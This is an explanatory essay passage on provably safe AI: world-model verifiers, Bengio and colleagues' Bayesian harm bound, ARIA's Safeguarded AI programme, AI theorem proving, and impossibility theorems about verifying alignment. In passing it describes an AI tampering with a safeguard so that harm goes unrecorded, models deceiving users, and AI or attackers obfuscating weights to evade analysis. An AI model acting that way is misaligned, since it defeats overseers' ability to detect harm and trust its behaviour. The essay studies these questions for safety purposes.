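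| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Plain-language rules that a black-box AI interprets | Standard tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten formal rules for a few simple properties | Randomised tests built from a template |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks recognising some concepts | Automated search for failures, using only outputs |
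| 5 | None, because the specification covers every possible world | Formal parts that AI wrote and people audited | The same search, also using internal states |
| 6 | – | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive safety | Search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
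| 9 | – | – | Proven upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. The top level for world models is suitable only for properties that don't depend on the environment, such as a program always returning a sorted list.

### Where readable parts would help

The AI can remain a black box in this scheme, which seems to remove the need to understand large networks. A proof that one schedule won't overload the grid can be short even if the network that produced the schedule has billions of weights. It matters more that the world model is readable than that the AI is, because people have to judge whether the world model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues expect a readable world model will often be easier to build than a readable AI. The rules of chess, for instance, are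 much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

Readable parts would also improve the specification. At level 4, a neural network might decide what counts as an injury, and a proof would then depend on whatever that network had learned. Level 5 requires replacing that network with parts people can audit. A concept layer like Steerling-8B's wouldn't be enough, since a named concept can activate on things its name doesn't cover.

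The proof doesn't have to be readable, because a few hundred lines of code can check a proof of any length. People only need to understand the checker, so Level 10 is unnecessary for formal proofs.

When an AI acts too quickly or too often for anyone to verify each output, someone has to prove in advance that the network behaves safely on all inputs. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, verification tools work better on modular and interpretable descriptions of a network. Another option is to replace the network. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, their co-author Max Tegmark described what he called a toy example, in which an automated method analyzed a network trained to add numbers, wrote a Python program for the algorithm it found, and proved the program correct for all numbers. If people then run the program instead of the network, slight errors in the explanation of the network don't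 matter.

### How the guarantee depends on the model

Suppose a verifier proves that a plan has at most a one in a million chance of causing harm according to the world model. The engineers think there is a 1% chance that the model omits something that matters, and in that case they can't rule out that harm is certain. The overall limit is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.010001

or about 1%. Making the proof a thousand times stronger would hardly change this, but halving the doubt about the model would halve it. The 1% is also the engineers' own judgement about what they might have missed, and no verifier can check it.

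The chance that the model is wrong at some point grows with the number of steps. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proven safe for n steps has a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ of being safe in reality. When ε is one in 10,000, this lower bound is 99% for 100 steps but 37% for 10,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving an AI for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues. They also want software to detect signs that the model is wrong and switch to a simpler backup system, since turning off the controller of a moving car, for example, would be dangerous.

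People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing what a person might do, without probabilities, and requiring the plan to be safe in every case. This resembles Kosoy's hypotheses that leave part of the world open. For example, a warehouse robot might have to stay safe wherever a nearby worker steps next. A longer list leaves fewer useful things the robot can do, and a list that includes a worker throwing himself under the wheels may rule out any movement.

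### A limit on harm when nobody knows the right model

The engineers in the example had one world model and a rough sense of how uncertain it was. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) instead consider many theories of the world and use data to work out how plausible each is. They compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. Following the average opinion is risky because that member may be in the minority. Following the most worried member is safe, but implausible theories would then block almost every action.

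Their compromise is to pick the theory τ with the highest value of

P(τ | data) × P(harm | action, τ, data)

and to use that theory's probability of harm as the limit. Suppose theory A gives an action a 0.1% chance of causing harm, theory B gives it a 90% chance, and the data so far make A 95% likely and B 5% likely. The average prediction is about 4.6%. The products are 0.00095 for A and 0.045 for B, so the method picks B and sets the limit at 90%, and a cautious operator would reject the action. If more data reduce B's probability to 0.01%, its product falls to 0.00009. The method then picks A, and the limit falls to 0.1%.

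Bengio and colleagues proved that after enough independent observations, the true probability of harm never exceeds this limit. The theorem doesn't establish how many observations are enough, so someone using the method too early could get a limit that is too low. Bengio and colleagues also derived limits for data that aren't independent, but these limits hold only with a certain probability.

The list must include the true theory from the start and give it a probability above zero. If every theory on the list omits the same thing, more data will only lead the method to the best of the wrong ones, so the 1% doubt in the earlier example remains. Developers need a source of data about harm, though they don't have to write down a definition of it. The paper leaves finding that source to future work. It also considers an AI that tampers with the safeguard by reaching states in which harm occurs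 but the system records no harm.

### Whether anyone can build the model

Critics think that useful world models can't be built for the dangers that matter most. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. For instance, engineers used formal verification to show that the Perseverance rover's Mars landing software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

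Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a verifier that limits the risk from any DNA or RNA sequence a customer orders. Dickson replies that precisely predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating the roughly 36 trillion cells of a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Even a good model would need measurements of the body's starting state. In 2024, Google researchers finished mapping a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. A whole brain at that level of detail would take up over a billion terabytes. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* thinks such proofs would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

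Social harms may have no clear boundary to model. A proof that a chatbot's answer won't contribute to misinformation would have to cover everyone who might later read it. A genuine photograph can also mislead people when someone posts it out of context, so it isn't clear what the specification should forbid.

A commenter on Dickson's post objected that guaranteed safe AI includes much narrower aims, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. This is a fair point, because a machine can compare an order with a list of known dangerous sequences without simulating anyone's body. But it would miss a new pathogen, and a stricter machine that accepted only sequences on an approved list would be useless for most research. Dickson's objection still holds for the broader check that Dalrymple and colleagues also propose.

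Their paper answers the general objection in three ways. A world model can include uncertainty about its own accuracy, so the guarantee weakens where the model is less reliable. An AI that could reliably carry out a complex plan against humanity would need accurate predictions, so accurate models must be possible. Finally, every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

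The last reply is the most convincing, since testing also assumes that the future will resemble the tests. The second is weaker than it looks, because an attacker only needs to predict the results of one plan that works, while a verifier has to cover everything the AI might cause. The attacker's predictions could also come from a network that nobody can interpret. Dickson adds that AI powerful enough to transform this kind of modelling will probably arrive too late to prevent the dangers.

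### Verifying neural networks

Neural network verification is still far from proving the properties that people worry about. Delegation Risk Framework's *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems* puts the upper limit at about a million neurons, and only in specialised cases. GPT-3 has nearly five million in its feed-forward layers, so the gap in size is much smaller than the gap in what the proofs cover. The proofs typically show that small changes to one input won't change the answer, or they limit how quickly the output can change as the input does. Neither kind of proof rules out that a model will deceive someone in a conversation unlike any the researchers examined.

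A certificate can make it easier to prove that a network controlling a machine is safe. Suppose a network keeps a grid's frequency near 50 hertz, and a deviation of 1 hertz is dangerous. Proving safety directly means following every possible sequence of future events. Instead, someone can look for a certificate, which is a quantity that measures danger, such as the square of the deviation. The verifier then only has to check a single step from each state, to show that when the quantity is below 1, the next step never increases it. If the grid starts 0.2 hertz away from 50, the quantity starts at 0.04 and can never reach 1.

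Real grids need more complicated certificates, which a second neural network can learn. Nora Ammann, who directs a British research programme on such methods, acknowledges that direct proofs about neural controllers may not be tractable, and considers these neural certificates a promising alternative (Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*). Checking a certificate takes much less computation than finding one. But the certificate applies only to the grid described by the equations, and a real grid with a faulty sensor may behave differently.

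### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under David "davidad" Dalrymple, who led the guaranteed safe AI paper. The programme originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper" that would let people use powerful AI with mathematical guarantees in fields such as energy and clinical trials. ARIA hoped that success would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only in this way.

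The plan had separate branches for mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. The tools branch supports 22 theory projects, including one led by Kosoy, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams had started work on applications. ARIA intended to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation that would train AI to write the models and proofs.

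ARIA cancelled that award in November 2025. In its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so ordinary commercial models would probably soon be able to do the work. ARIA redirected the £18 million to the tools.

ARIA then dropped the planned second phase, on applications to physical systems, and turned to cybersecurity. It had intended the programme to offer an alternative to general access through chatbots, but concluded from the fast pace of progress that developers would not keep high-risk AI from being openly available. Ammann took over as director, with Dalrymple as an adviser. In her new plan, from May 2026, she concedes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely and makes society's resilience the main goal.

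By December 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets include systems for containing AI agents and code used on millions of Android devices. The results so far are mostly preparatory. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. ARIA has not announced a working gatekeeper for a general-purpose AI, and the programme ends in 2027.

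This change of direction matches the critics' distinction between software and the physical world. Software is already made of symbols, so a proof about code needs a much smaller model of the world than a proof about a biological virus does. But verified software protects people from AI mainly by leaving attackers fewer weaknesses to exploit. *Formal Verification is Overrated* doesn't treat such work as a substitute for making AI itself safe.

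### What AI theorem-proving changes

The labor involved used to be the main reason that few people verified software. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years, or roughly one line per person per day, according to Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026). On a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, general-purpose AI models wrote code and proved it correct for 82% of tasks in the best of three proof languages and 27% in the worst. In 2026 a team used a general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found on nearly every computer, in the proof language Lean. They proved that decompressing a compressed file always restores the original exactly.

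The change has been faster in mathematics. About 45% of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October 2026 came with Lean code, according to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can verify their own papers.

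These advances mostly help the verifier. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed training an AI that would interact only with a proof checker and know almost nothing about the outside world, so that it could do this work safely. General models now do much of the work without special training. But verification doesn't establish what a virus does to the body or what people would count as harm, and Ammann acknowledges that getting the specification and assumptions right for a real system is still hard.

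Xena shows how easily a formal statement can differ from the intended one. A short, plausible-looking Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well formed, though it would reject any supposed proof. For about 38 of OpenAI's results, the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture from 1960, but its code proves only a corollary.

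Longer statements are harder to check. The AI company Axiom produced a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, because a mistaken definition would probably have made the theorem false.

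That reassurance doesn't apply to safety specifications, where a mistake can make the proof easier. Suppose a hospital wants to guarantee that its AI never leaks patient records, but the specification forbids sending them by email and omits file uploads. This weaker requirement is easier to prove than the intended one, and the checker will correctly accept the proof.

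## Impossibility theorems about verifying alignment

Even with a perfect specification, developers would still have to show that an AI system meets it. Several recent papers claim to prove that this is impossible. Most of them build on theorems about computation that were proved decades ago, but it is less clear what those theorems imply about any particular AI system.

### Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will stop or run forever on that input. If such a program existed, we could write a second program that runs the first on the second's own code and then does the opposite of what the first predicts.

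No program can correctly classify every possible assistant as safe or unsafe. For any program P, one can build an assistant that responds to every message by first running P. If P finishes, the assistant gives instructions for making a weapon; otherwise it never replies. The assistant misbehaves exactly when P finishes, so a checker that classified every assistant correctly would also solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can do.

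Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the undecidability of the halting problem to every property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. It doesn't apply to properties of the code itself, such as its length. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem to AI by assuming a judge function that accepts or rejects each output. No program can then decide, for every AI system, whether the judge would accept all its outputs.

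The theorem concerns checkers that have to handle every program. Many individual programs are easy to check. If P just adds 2 and 2 and stops, the assistant is obviously dangerous. A few programs can't be checked. Suppose P searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics and stops if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the assistant is harmless, but Kurt Gödel showed that nobody can prove this from the axioms. Developers have no reason to build an assistant like that.

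### Systems with a limited number of inputs

A language model that reads and writes a fixed number of tokens always stops, so someone could in principle test every input. Agarwal (2026) acknowledges in *No Certificate for Alignment* that Rice's theorem therefore doesn't apply to it. For such models, Agarwal relies on a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A computer can quickly confirm that an input breaks a rule, but probably no method can quickly find such an input in every network that has one.

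Agarwal concludes that no verifier can have all three of these properties:

- Soundness: it never approves a misaligned system.
- Completeness: it approves every aligned system.
- Tractability: its running time is at most polynomial in the size of the system.

This follows from the NP-completeness result if, as nearly everyone believes, NP-complete problems have no fast general solution. But that result describes the hardest networks of each size, and a given network may be easy to verify.

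Agarwal's experiment, for example, uses a network with two inputs and 32 neurons, trained to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square. A fast method that tracks only the range of possible values at each layer could certify up to 49% of the square, but failed on areas covering 64% or more. Agarwal presents this as the gap that the theory predicts, but the limit came from the fast method. Each neuron switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 regions. The network is linear within each region, so an exact check only has to look at the regions' corners. The network was also right on only 95% of a grid of test points, so the property may not hold across the whole square.

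Agarwal also argues that no finite set of tests can certify behaviour on infinitely many inputs. Suppose a system receives a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than a fixed threshold. It counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only when x is between those two numbers, so a tester who never tries that range can't tell them apart.

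Anyone who can read the threshold, though, can compare it with 0.05. Although Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system, including its parameters, the proof covers only verifiers that try inputs and observe outputs. The proof is sound for testing, but it does not rule out methods that read the weights.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that restricting AI to finite computers doesn't solve the problem. An exhaustive search can settle whether one finite system is safe, but for some specifications deciding this is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Gumbau Mezquita also claims that no method can be faster than exponential if P (the problems solvable in polynomial time) differs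 from PSPACE. But that assumption rules out only polynomial-time methods, and many running times lie between polynomial and exponential.

Showing that a property holds on finite systems of every size is harder still. The problem is co-RE-complete, which means that a search through larger and larger systems will eventually find a counterexample if there is one, but no algorithm can confirm in every case that there is none. This follows from a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. People can still prove particular claims of this kind, such as that a sorting program works on lists of every length.

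Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it does can have a lasting certificate of safety. The proof applies Rice's theorem to whether a rewrite preserves a program's status as safe or unsafe. No algorithm can decide this for every program, but the conclusion about certificates doesn't follow, even in the paper's own example. In that example, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and the rewrite makes any program answer only the input 0 and run forever on all others. If we know that a program is safe now, we know that the rewrite will make it unsafe. In general we can't tell whether a program was safe before the rewrite, but the conclusion is about programs we already know are safe.

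A system can also keep changing and remain safe. For example, an assistant could rewrite itself every night but reach the outside world only through a fixed module that limits it to a list of approved messages. Its choice of messages may never stabilize, but every message it sends will be on the list. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the permitted changes can avoid the theorem, though this somewhat reduces the system's ability to improve itself. The theorem is therefore a problem for plans that allow unrestricted self-modification.

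The paper also argues that one AI can't solve the problem by supervising another, because an adequate supervisor would have to be as general as the AI it supervises, and so just as hard to verify. But a supervisor that requires a proof of safety needs only a small proof checker, even if the proof was hard to find.

### The Alignment Trap

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) claims to give five independent reasons why safe, highly capable AI is impossible. The best supported is that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete. The proof starts from a logical formula whose variables are each true or false, and builds a system that behaves safely exactly when the formula is true. The system is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for every combination of values. One counterexample would refute this, but there is probably no fast way to confirm it for every formula.

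Yao says that this difficulty remains even when people tolerate a few errors, but the proof covers only error rates below 1 in 2ᵐ. Since there are 2ᵐ possible inputs, a single bad one gives an error rate of exactly 1 in 2ᵐ, so the proof applies only when there are no errors.

Yao also places a practical standard of one error in a billion inside the intractable range. That standard is below 1 in 2ᵐ only if m is 29 or less. With 29 variables there are about 537 million inputs, which a computer can check one by one. With more variables, the proof no longer covers the standard, and random testing becomes an option. If a system makes no errors in 3 billion independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on such inputs is below one in a billion. Such testing is feasible, though it is demanding and covers only inputs like the ones tested.

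Another of the five arguments is that safe systems have zero volume in the space of possible weights, so training will almost never find one. The proof assumes that a system's safety margin changes continuously with its weights. But if a system has more margin than it needs, continuity implies that systems with sufficiently similar weights are also safe, so the set of safe systems has positive volume. In Yao's experiment, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) also met a safety threshold. Yao cites this result as support for zero volume, although the threshold was looser than the theorem's.

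Another argument is that if only one function on a set of inputs is safe, it is a tiny fraction of all the functions a flexible network could represent. This would matter if developers picked functions at random. But only one function adds two numbers correctly, and people easily write programs that add.

### Whether anyone can specify harm completely

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, makes a different kind of argument, that no specification can capture everything that counts as harm. Entropy, H(O), measures how uncertain we are about whether an action is harmful. Mutual information, I(O; I), measures how much of that uncertainty a specification removes. Young's central theorem is

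I(O; I) < H(O)

If half of all actions are harmful, whether an action is harmful has an entropy of 1 bit. A specification that misclassifies 10% of harmful actions and 10% of harmless ones provides about 0.53 bits of this information, compared with 1 bit for a perfect specification.

Information theory guarantees that the mutual information I(O; I) can't exceed the entropy H(O), but it allows them to be equal. Young only sketches a proof that they can't be, arguing that harm is external to the specification and so contains information that the specification lacks. If "external" means "not fully captured", this assumes the conclusion. If it just means that harm exists independently of the specification, the argument fails for other external facts. For example, the rules of chess exist independently of any program, yet a program can correctly classify every move as legal or illegal.

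Even if the theorem were true, safety wouldn't require a perfect specification. Suppose a cautious specification forbids every harmful action and half of the harmless ones. It supplies only 0.31 bits, less than the specification with 10% errors, but it permits no harmful actions, while the one with errors permits a tenth of them. On Young's proposed measure of how well aligned a system is, I(O; I)/H(O), the cautious specification would count as more dangerous.

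Young's examples are more convincing than the theorem. A hospital may have to choose between treating one severely injured patient and five with moderate injuries. People disagree about which choice does less harm, and more data wouldn't settle the disagreement. But a specification could still be limited to clear cases of harm, as Carlsmith suggests.

Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* also gives a reason to keep specifications short. It analyses how much a group of people and AI systems must communicate to reach approximate agreement on a set of objectives. With enough objectives or participants, some communication overhead is unavoidable, however rational the participants are and however much computing power they have. This result is harder to avoid by relaxing the standard, because it already allows approximate agreement, but developers could still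 reduce the number of objectives.

### Two kinds of worst case

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that alignment has no well-defined target, that nobody can guarantee it in open-ended use, and that it wouldn't be enough to keep society safe. For the second claim, Großmann cites Agarwal and Yao, along with evidence that monitoring and training can fail. The position is more modest than the title suggests, because Großmann acknowledges that the complexity results describe worst cases and that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified aims under restricted conditions.

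Großmann defends using worst cases because a general guarantee must hold even in rare and difficult situations. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) similarly argues that when a system passes 99.9% of a benchmark, its few failures are better evidence about its safety than the score is. Both arguments are good reasons to require that a given system behave safely on its worst inputs. But the hardness theorems are about the worst systems, and a developer who needs a guarantee for every input to one model doesn't need a method that works for every model.

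Yao's defence, that capable AI will seek out edge cases, is also about inputs. The hardest systems would matter if an AI, or an attacker, deliberately made a model difficult to analyse, for example by obfuscating its weights. Großmann cites a related result by Sarah Ball and colleagues, who constructed language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. The best protection may be refusing to deploy a model that nobody can verify.

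### Writing programs that people can check

Refusing unverified models means giving up completeness, because some of those models will be safe. Programmers already accept this kind of loss. A type checker rejects any program that it can't show to be free of certain errors, such as using text where a number is needed. Some rejected programs would have worked, so programmers rewrite them in a form that the checker accepts.

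The developers of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, avoided features of C that make proofs difficult. CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, comes with a computer-checked proof that the translated program behaves as the original prescribes. For the difficult task of deciding which values to keep in the processor's fastest memory, CompCert uses an unverified procedure to propose an answer and a verified checker to accept or reject it.

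The seL4 example also shows that unpredictable programs can be subject to proven limits. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in undecidable ways. But however unpredictable the programs running on seL4 are, the kernel's proofs establish, given assumptions about the hardware, that they can't bypass its limits on which memory they may change.

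Melo and colleagues similarly propose building AI systems from parts with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties. In their simplest design, a judge checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. Every final output is therefore acceptable to the judge, regardless of how the model works internally.

The guarantee requires the model to stop, and it can fail when an agent runs the model in a loop, because the judge has approved only individual outputs. Melo and colleagues therefore want a counter that forces the whole system to stop. They argue that the system's other properties then become decidable, but this also requires a limit on the inputs. For example, a program could take a number n, run another program P for n steps, and misbehave if P has finished by then. This program always stops, but deciding whether it misbehaves for any n is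 equivalent to deciding whether P ever stops, which is the halting problem.

They also recommend designing models to be interpretable from the beginning instead of explaining them after training. The theorems support this advice because an arbitrary trained network may be hard to verify, but choosing the right architecture can make certain questions easy to answer. For example, computing Steerling-8B's limit on the influence of its named concepts takes one simple calculation per concept.

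Some questions about a model remain hard to answer even when its form is readable. In a bilinear layer, the largest value an output can reach on inputs of length one is the largest eigenvalue of that output's symmetric interaction matrix, which is easy to compute. If the inputs are instead pixels, each between 0 and 1, finding the output's largest value is NP-hard in general. Sparse networks can also encode hard logic problems. Designers therefore need to choose a structure that suits the property they want to prove.

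### What design doesn't cover

The seL4 team could write down what a kernel should do before writing the code, but nobody has written a comparable specification for a helpful answer. Melo and colleagues assume a correct judge. Developers can't derive a specification from people's behaviour alone, because inferring what people want from what they do requires assumptions about the mistakes they make. A language model also learns most of its behaviour from data. A designer can guarantee that only 32 named concepts are active at once, but not that training has given each one the meaning its name suggests.

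A valid proof can also depend on a condition that often fails in practice. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes computer-checked certificates for systems built around language models, including one about how sensitive a text's numerical representation is to edits. That certificate is sound, but the inequality it depends on held for 98 to 100% of long paragraphs and only 20 to 30% of short adversarial queries.

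Proofs also have to be updated when a system changes. People can do this when they modify a kernel, but developers may retrain a model often, and an agent may change its own memory or tools while working. Gumbau Mezquita points out that a new version will act before anyone has verified it unless the system waits. Waiting makes the system less useful, and limiting the system to changes that preserve the proof may prevent improvements.

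Neither measure covers changes in the world around the system. Großmann describes predictive policing software that sends more police to areas with more recorded crime. The extra police record more crime there, and the software learns from those records and then sends even more police. A proof that the software always ranks areas correctly by recorded crime would remain valid throughout this cycle.
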